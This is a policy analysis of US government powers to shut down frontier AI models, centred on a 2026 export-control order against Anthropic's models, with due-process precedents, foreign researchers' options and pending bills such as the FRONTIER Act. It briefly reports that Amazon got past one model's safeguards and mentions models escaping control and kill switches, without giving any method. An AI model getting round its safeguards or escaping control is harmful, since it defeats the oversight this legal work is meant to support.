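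### A right to see the unclassified evidence

The best precedent for demanding to see the government's evidence is the case of Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. In 2012 Ralls bought four small wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. Nobody told the company what evidence the decision was based on.

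In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. The company was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The court did not require the government to reveal classified material, and it did not review whether the President was right about the risk. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

The same court applied a similar rule on August 18, 2026, to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. The government must warn a company before listing it and show it the unclassified material, unless there is a particular need for speed. But the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered, because the court had found only procedural errors.

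Anthropic could have cited *Ralls* in June, and a company that received a similar letter now could cite Hesai's case as well. Anthropic owns its models, and the letter stopped it from providing them to most of the world. Even if it had won on this point, it might have received only a file of documents and a deadline for replying while the models stayed off. The file might not have included the most important evidence. In a lawsuit over an export control, Part 756 allows the government to show classified information to the judge alone.

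### Deference on security clearances

The government would probably rely most on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a laborer at a naval base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a security clearance because of his criminal record and a past drinking problem, and then dismissed him. The Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not second-guess the refusal. It said that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance" and that the agencies responsible for secrets should be the ones to predict who might leak them.

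*Egan* is an imperfect comparison for a frontier laboratory, although officials in both cases have to judge whether someone can be trusted with something dangerous. The submarine secrets in *Egan* belonged to the government, whereas the models belonged to Anthropic. The Navy had also investigated Egan himself, while Lutnick made no judgment in his letter about any individual engineer.

*Egan* would apply much more directly if the researcher's job needed a clearance, for example on a classified Pentagon contract. It might also become more relevant if the government started vetting laboratory staff individually, because each refusal would then look more like a clearance decision.

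### One researcher's options

Suppose a Canadian engineer on an H-1B visa has spent a year in San Francisco building the safeguards for a model. BIS sends her employer a letter barring every foreign person from the model. She hears about it from her manager, and the export rules don't require the company to show her the letter.

| Route | Her employer | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| License application | Applies for one person at a time | Supplies her passport and resume |
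| Appeal under Part 756 | Probably available | Arguably available |
| *Ultra vires* suit | Available, very hard to win | Probably available, just as hard to win |
| Constitutional suit | Speech and due process claims | A due process claim, weak against a general ban |
| Negotiation | Available | Only through her employer |

The company decides whether to apply for a license for a foreign researcher. It may file first for the two or three people it can't replace, or move her to another project instead of applying. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses a license, it notifies the company. The average review takes about as long as the grace period for an H-1B worker who loses her job, so a researcher who has lost hers could run out of time before BIS answers.

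A researcher might be able to appeal to BIS herself. The rule covers "any person" whom an action affects directly, and losing her project is a direct effect in any ordinary sense. BIS could argue that the letter regulates only her employer. Her 45 days to appeal would also run from the date on a letter she may never have seen, and she would have to explain precisely why the letter was wrong.

Standing should be easier for her to establish than it was for Legion. The letter forbids her employer to give her access, so she can no longer do her job. If a court set the letter aside, the company could restore her access, although no court would order it to.

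She also has constitutional rights, because the Fifth Amendment protects every "person" in the United States, including foreigners. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court recognized that the amendment protects people from unreasonable government interference with their chosen profession. William Greene was an engineer who lost a private job because the government had revoked his clearance on the word of informants he could not question. The Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorized that procedure.

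Unlike Greene, she has no accusations to answer. Due process usually gives people a hearing about facts that concern them individually, not about a rule that covers a large group. If BIS had said that she in particular might pass secrets to Russia, she could demand the unclassified evidence and dispute it. Because the letter bars every foreign person, the government can say that the only relevant facts are her citizenship and immigration status, which she doesn't dispute. This makes a blanket ban harder for her to fight in court than a personal accusation, even though the ban rests on less evidence about her.

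A foreign researcher could argue that the ban discriminates against foreigners, but courts are lenient when the federal government treats foreigners differently from citizens. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress deny some of them Medicare coverage. Her best reply is that Congress itself made the decision in *Diaz*, whereas the Commerce Department stretched a statute about exports to impose the ban.

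Employment law gives a researcher on a work visa little recourse against her employer. The federal law against citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing generally doesn't protect visa holders, and it allows discrimination that another law requires. It does protect permanent residents if a company bars them out of excessive caution. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export compliance checks had placed unnecessary demands on permanent residents.

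If she did the same job from the company's Toronto office, she would lose most of her constitutional arguments as well. The Supreme Court said in 2020, in a case about foreign aid groups, that foreign citizens outside American territory do not have rights under the US Constitution. Her employer could still sue over its own rights.

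## What would a narrow, transparent and appealable power look like?

A narrow power would still let the government shut off a dangerous model within hours. But officials would then have to state the danger, restrict only the people and uses that create it, and show their evidence to someone outside the department that issued the order. The order would expire unless they could justify it again.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill that comes closest to creating such a power. If it had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and the government's evidence. But the bill does not protect foreign employees, and it would have let Commerce keep an order as short as the June one unpublished and almost entirely exempt from court review.

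### The argument in five steps

Supporters of a narrower power rarely set out their whole argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A broad order restricts many people who pose no danger.
2. If the reasons are secret, nobody outside the government can find the mistakes.
3. Officials who need no stated standard can reward friends and punish critics.
4. Other companies cannot follow a rule they have never seen.
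5. A published standard and an independent review would reduce all four problems.

The June order is good evidence for the first step. It treated a British engineer in San Francisco the same as a Russian intelligence officer, and two weeks later Lutnick himself let Anthropic's foreign staff use the more dangerous of the two models again.

On the second, Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. The controls ended without any official publishing a finding, so the public still can't tell whether the flaw was serious, as David Sacks claimed, or minor, as Anthropic did. Even if the order was right, other developers couldn't learn from it which flaws would justify a recall.

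For the third, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. He also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but suspicion does damage even if officials acted honestly. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a widespread belief that senior officials pick favorites, and an order against a company already fighting the Pentagon was bound to look like revenge to some people.

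The fourth step matters most to laboratories that received no letter, which is why Khawam and Schnabel, in Just Security, wanted the government to publish its rules for vetting foreign staff. Even Anthropic had no agreed test to meet. While the models were still offline, Anthropic's talks with the administration turned to developing a common technical framework for judging future jailbreaks, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

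The fifth step needs the most defense. The standard has to be narrow as well as public, because a public rule can still be far too broad. The published AI Diffusion Rule, for example, required a license to send the most advanced weights to any country. A published rule that barred every foreign national from every frontier model would be easy to follow and would do more harm than the June letter did. A broad standard also limits review, because if the law lets Commerce act whenever it sees a national security concern, a judge can do little except confirm that Commerce saw one.

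### What its supporters want

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the government should have more power over AI models than it has now, with limits on how it uses that power. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models to outside testing, and the government could block or reverse a release if a model failed. The testers could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. He says tougher measures may become necessary if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

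Amodei asks for protection against favoritism but does not explain how it would work. In a framework released with the essay, Anthropic (2026) gives several options:

- The agency would have to ask a court to impose a remedy. In an emergency it could act first, but the remedy would lapse if no court upheld it within a set time.
- The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and never on its own assessment.
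- It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards.
- Developers could get fast court review.

The second option would have been a serious weakness in June. Officials relied on a report from Amazon and, reportedly, a check by the National Security Agency, neither of which was the kind of independent evaluation the framework describes. If an evaluator had passed Fable 5 a week earlier, the agency might have had to leave it running whatever its own experts thought. Anthropic offers these as options to combine, so it isn't committed to this one.

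Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The framework partly addresses this by exempting developers with less than $500 million in annual AI revenue, unless they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The testing would still burden a rival just above those limits more than it would burden Anthropic.

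OpenAI's proposal is weaker on this point because its evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute also warns that most of what the scheme needs to work does not exist yet. Anthropic's plan has much the same problem, since it too relies on qualified evaluators, and Anthropic admits there are not yet enough of them.

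Others are more concerned with limiting the executive. Rozenshtein called the June order a "standardless export letter" and wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch models on and off. Conner would allow a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Council on Foreign Relations president Froman expects "ad hoc legal contortions" to continue until there is a statute, but does not say what that statute should contain.

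Of these proposals, only Khawam and Schnabel's deals properly with foreign employees. Amodei's conditions do not mention nationality, so Congress could enact them all and still leave his company's foreign engineers exposed to another order.

### The case for keeping the power broad

The government's defenders can argue that it must act quickly, because someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards can share it with thousands of people in an afternoon, and nobody can recall stolen weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) favors requiring approval before release but warns that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Most supporters of a narrower power accept this and would let officials act first and hold the hearing later. That avoids the initial delay, but in the following weeks the few experts who understand the threat would have to spend time preparing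 a legal case about it.

Explaining an order can also be dangerous. A finding might reveal how American intelligence learned that a foreign agency was trying to obtain a model. AI orders carry a further risk, because a clear account of how Amazon got past Fable's safeguards would have taught readers to do the same. Officials can redact those passages, but a company can't do much with a heavily redacted explanation.

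Companies also design products around published limits. After BIS published thresholds for advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia made a version of its A100 for China that stayed just below them, and BIS had to tighten the rule a year later. AI developers could similarly design models to stay below a limit on training computation. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder by counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

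However, that bill would let Commerce raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Anthropic's framework starts at a tenth of that figure and notes that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. If it does, the bill would gradually stop covering some of the models it was written for.

### Export controls as leverage

Another defense of broad powers is that they already work, as Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued in an interview with The Information in October 2026. Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, where he is responsible for relations with the laboratories.

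A White House official had already named export controls as a possible way to pressure AI companies. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, when asked, agreed that they were an appropriate way to do so. He cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of certain technologies. He said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. He was also skeptical of AI companies that ask for regulation, and suggested that some want the government to stop everyone so that their rivals don't get ahead.

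Michael is right about the speed. The June order took both models offline the same evening, and within two weeks Anthropic had agreed to cooperate on future releases. A company that expected months of hearings might have refused for longer. Broad powers also let officials respond to dangers that legislators did not foresee.

But using export controls to keep companies in line is different from using them to keep a model away from foreign spies. Under export law, officials assess what might happen if a particular person receives a particular item, not whether the developer has been cooperative. If officials can use the same power for both purposes, a company can't tell whether it should repair its safeguards or improve its relations with the White House. A published standard would take away some of the leverage Michael values, which is a large part of its appeal to people worried about favoritism.

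His examples also support his argument less than they seem to. The encryption controls came with a munitions list that exporters could read, and the government dropped most of the controls after years of lawsuits and lobbying.

### Three existing kinds of recourse

The United States already has procedures for publishing a new control quickly and for reviewing secret judgments about individuals, but none would fit a frontier laboratory without changes.

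| | What the affected person gets | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary 0Y521 control | A public rule to read, and usually a chance to comment | BIS, with the Defense and State Departments |
| Industrial security clearance | Written reasons, a hearing and an appeal | An administrative judge, then an appeal board |
| No-fly list | Confirmation of being on the list, sometimes a summary of the reasons, and a chance to reply in writing | The head of the Transportation Security Administration, then a court |

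BIS created the 0Y521 category in 2012 for sensitive items not yet on the Commerce Control List. BIS publishes a technical description of the item, and exporters then need a license for every destination except Canada. The control lapses after a year unless BIS renews it. Mayer Brown suggested using this category for frontier models.

In January 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed a narrow export control on one kind of AI, software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The rule covered only programs that had all four features it listed, so a company could quickly check its own product. BIS took comments after the rule was in force, which shows that a control can be both public and immediate. BIS renewed the control more than once, but there is little public evidence about whether it kept the software from anyone dangerous.

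A 0Y521 control would be better for a foreign engineer than a secret letter, because she could read it. But she would get no hearing, and she might lose a remedy, since BIS's appeal process probably covers letters but does not cover regulations.

**Clearances.** After William Greene won his case in 1959, President Eisenhower ordered a hearing process for employees of private contractors. A worker who may lose a clearance now gets a written statement of reasons, as detailed as national security permits. He can answer it, bring a lawyer and question most witnesses before an administrative judge. The Defense Department publishes the decisions without names.

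This process has lasted more than sixty years, which is good evidence that a government can hold individual hearings and still protect official secrets. But it is slow, and workers often lose because the judge must resolve doubts in favor of national security. It would also help few foreign engineers, because clearances ordinarily go only to US citizens.

Until 2014, a traveler who asked why she could not board a plane got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that she was on the no-fly list. Thirteen Americans sued, and in *Latif v. Holder* a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this procedure violated due process. As a result of the lawsuit, the government told seven of them a few months later that they were not on the list. It did not say whether they had ever been on it, so its answer does not prove that any of the seven had been listed by mistake.

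Under the revised process, American citizens and permanent residents can learn whether they are on the list and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons. Some summaries contain very little detail, and there is no live hearing. A federal appeals court upheld the new process in 2019. An AI law that borrowed this process should guarantee a minimum amount of information, because otherwise a laboratory could win the right to a summary and learn nothing from it. The law would also have to cover foreign nationals on work visas, whom the no-fly process leaves out.

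### China's published draft

China's commerce ministry was more open about its own controls. On October 16, 2026, it published a draft list, with technical thresholds, of 23 AI technologies that would need export approval, and invited comments. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases.

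A Chinese developer could therefore learn from the draft whether a foreign customer's prompt counts as an export, which Anthropic could not learn from Lutnick's letter. But China had time to consult because it was writing a general policy, while the United States was responding to a reported flaw in one model. Exporters must also register the listed technologies in advance while the list is still a draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Publishing a list also doesn't give anyone a right of appeal, and a Chinese company would probably have even less chance than an American one of persuading a court to overrule its government on national security.

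### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, certain acts that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

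The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Before issuing it, he would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explained in writing why there was no time. The developer could then demand a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. He would have to hand over all the information he relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could challenge the final order in the federal trial court in Washington under the ordinary standard of review, which Congress has removed for export controls.

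This is a large improvement on a letter that lasts "until further notice". The text has several gaps, though, and the June order would have slipped through most of them:

- The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congress would get a copy of a provisional order within three days.
- Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on certain constitutional claims.
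- The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, and he makes the final decision himself.
- He must prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if he has already published methods for one, which gives him a reason not to publish any.
- An order may restrict "particular persons or categories of persons". Nothing in the section stops the Secretary from choosing foreign nationals as the category, and only the developer can ask for a hearing.

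The sponsors tried to stop officials from using other laws to avoid these limits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the new power as the exclusive means of restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick gave a different ground in his letter, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could cite the same risk and argue that the FRONTIER Act didn't apply. Congress could close this gap by extending the Act to any export control that has the effect of shutting down a model inside the United States.

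### The other bills, and the next Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Developers would have to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, and the Secretary could order them to do so after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Summaries of the bill differ on when the Secretary could act. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to a system that "can cause" catastrophic harm, while Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* refers to a deployed model that causes it. The difference matters because an order under the second version would come too late to prevent the first disaster. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

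Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make the largest developers submit models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer would at least know in advance that it had to pass a test.

The ENFORCE Act, an earlier House bill that did not become law, would have let BIS require licenses to export AI systems. Cremean objected that it covered any system that someone could foreseeably modify to pose a serious security risk, which might include ordinary face recognition software. The bill would have made Commerce's authority clearer than it was in June, but hardly narrower.

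Congress had passed none of these bills by the November 2026 elections. Two House committees received the FRONTIER Act on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, committees had cleared 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

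Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help a bill that limits the executive, and the FRONTIER Act already has sponsors from both parties. But President Trump would have to sign such a bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto, and his officials have just described broad export powers as useful.

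### The June order under a narrower law

Suppose Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act before June with a few changes. An order would still take effect at once, but it could cover only the people and uses that its reasons justify. Within three days, Commerce would give the company a written technical finding with the classified parts removed. A reviewer from outside the department, with a security clearance and technical staff, would see everything and rule within 14 days, or the order would expire. Foreign employees would keep their access unless the finding specifically concerned them, and anyone who lost access would get notice and a chance to reply.

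| | What happened | Under the narrower law |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 customers | Lost access on June 12 and regained it from July 1 | Lose access on June 12; regain it by June 26 unless the reviewer upholds the order |
| Organizations using Mythos 5 | Lost access on June 12; some regained it from June 26 | Probably keep access |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Barred from Mythos 5 until June 26 and from Fable 5 until June 30 | Keep working |
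| Evidence | Verbal only, according to Anthropic | A written finding by June 15 and a ruling by June 26 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Limited release at the government's request | No change |

Anthropic's foreign employees would have gained the most from such a power. The complaint was that the public could get past Fable's safeguards, which had nothing to do with any engineer's citizenship. The people who knew the safeguards best could have started repairing them that night. If the government had evidence that a particular engineer might copy the weights for a foreign intelligence service, it could still have barred her immediately and told her as much of the reason as was safe.

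Mythos 5 would probably have stayed available too. It lacked Fable's public safeguards, so a way to bypass them was no reason to withdraw it from a hospital or power company that Anthropic had already approved. If officials' real concern was SK Telecom, they would have had to name the company, which Anthropic had already cut off.

Fable's customers would have noticed little difference at first, because an order that matched the danger would have shut the model off for everyone, including Americans, as actually happened. The reviewer's deadline would have fallen on June 26, four days before Lutnick lifted the controls. The FRONTIER Act as written would have been slower. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on June 13, the Secretary would have had until July 13 to decide.

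The larger change is that Commerce would have needed evidence that the bypass could contribute to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. If the bypass revealed only a few minor, known bugs, as Anthropic said, the order should have failed. If it could make a cyber weapon work, as Sacks said, a reviewer who had seen the classified evidence would have upheld the order, and Anthropic could no longer have called it a misunderstanding. Other developers would have learned from either ruling how serious a bypass must be to justify an order.

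A reviewer would have been less help if officials had a hidden motive. She could have noticed that an order didn't fit its stated reason, but she could not easily have told whether officials acted because of SK Telecom, the Pentagon dispute or real alarm about the bypass.

She also could not review an arrangement that a company had accepted. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, so there was no order to appeal. When the controls on Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic said the model was cleared for US organizations and that it would coordinate with the government on access for other partners at home and abroad, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A foreign hospital still waiting for Mythos in July also had no order to appeal or published standard to meet.
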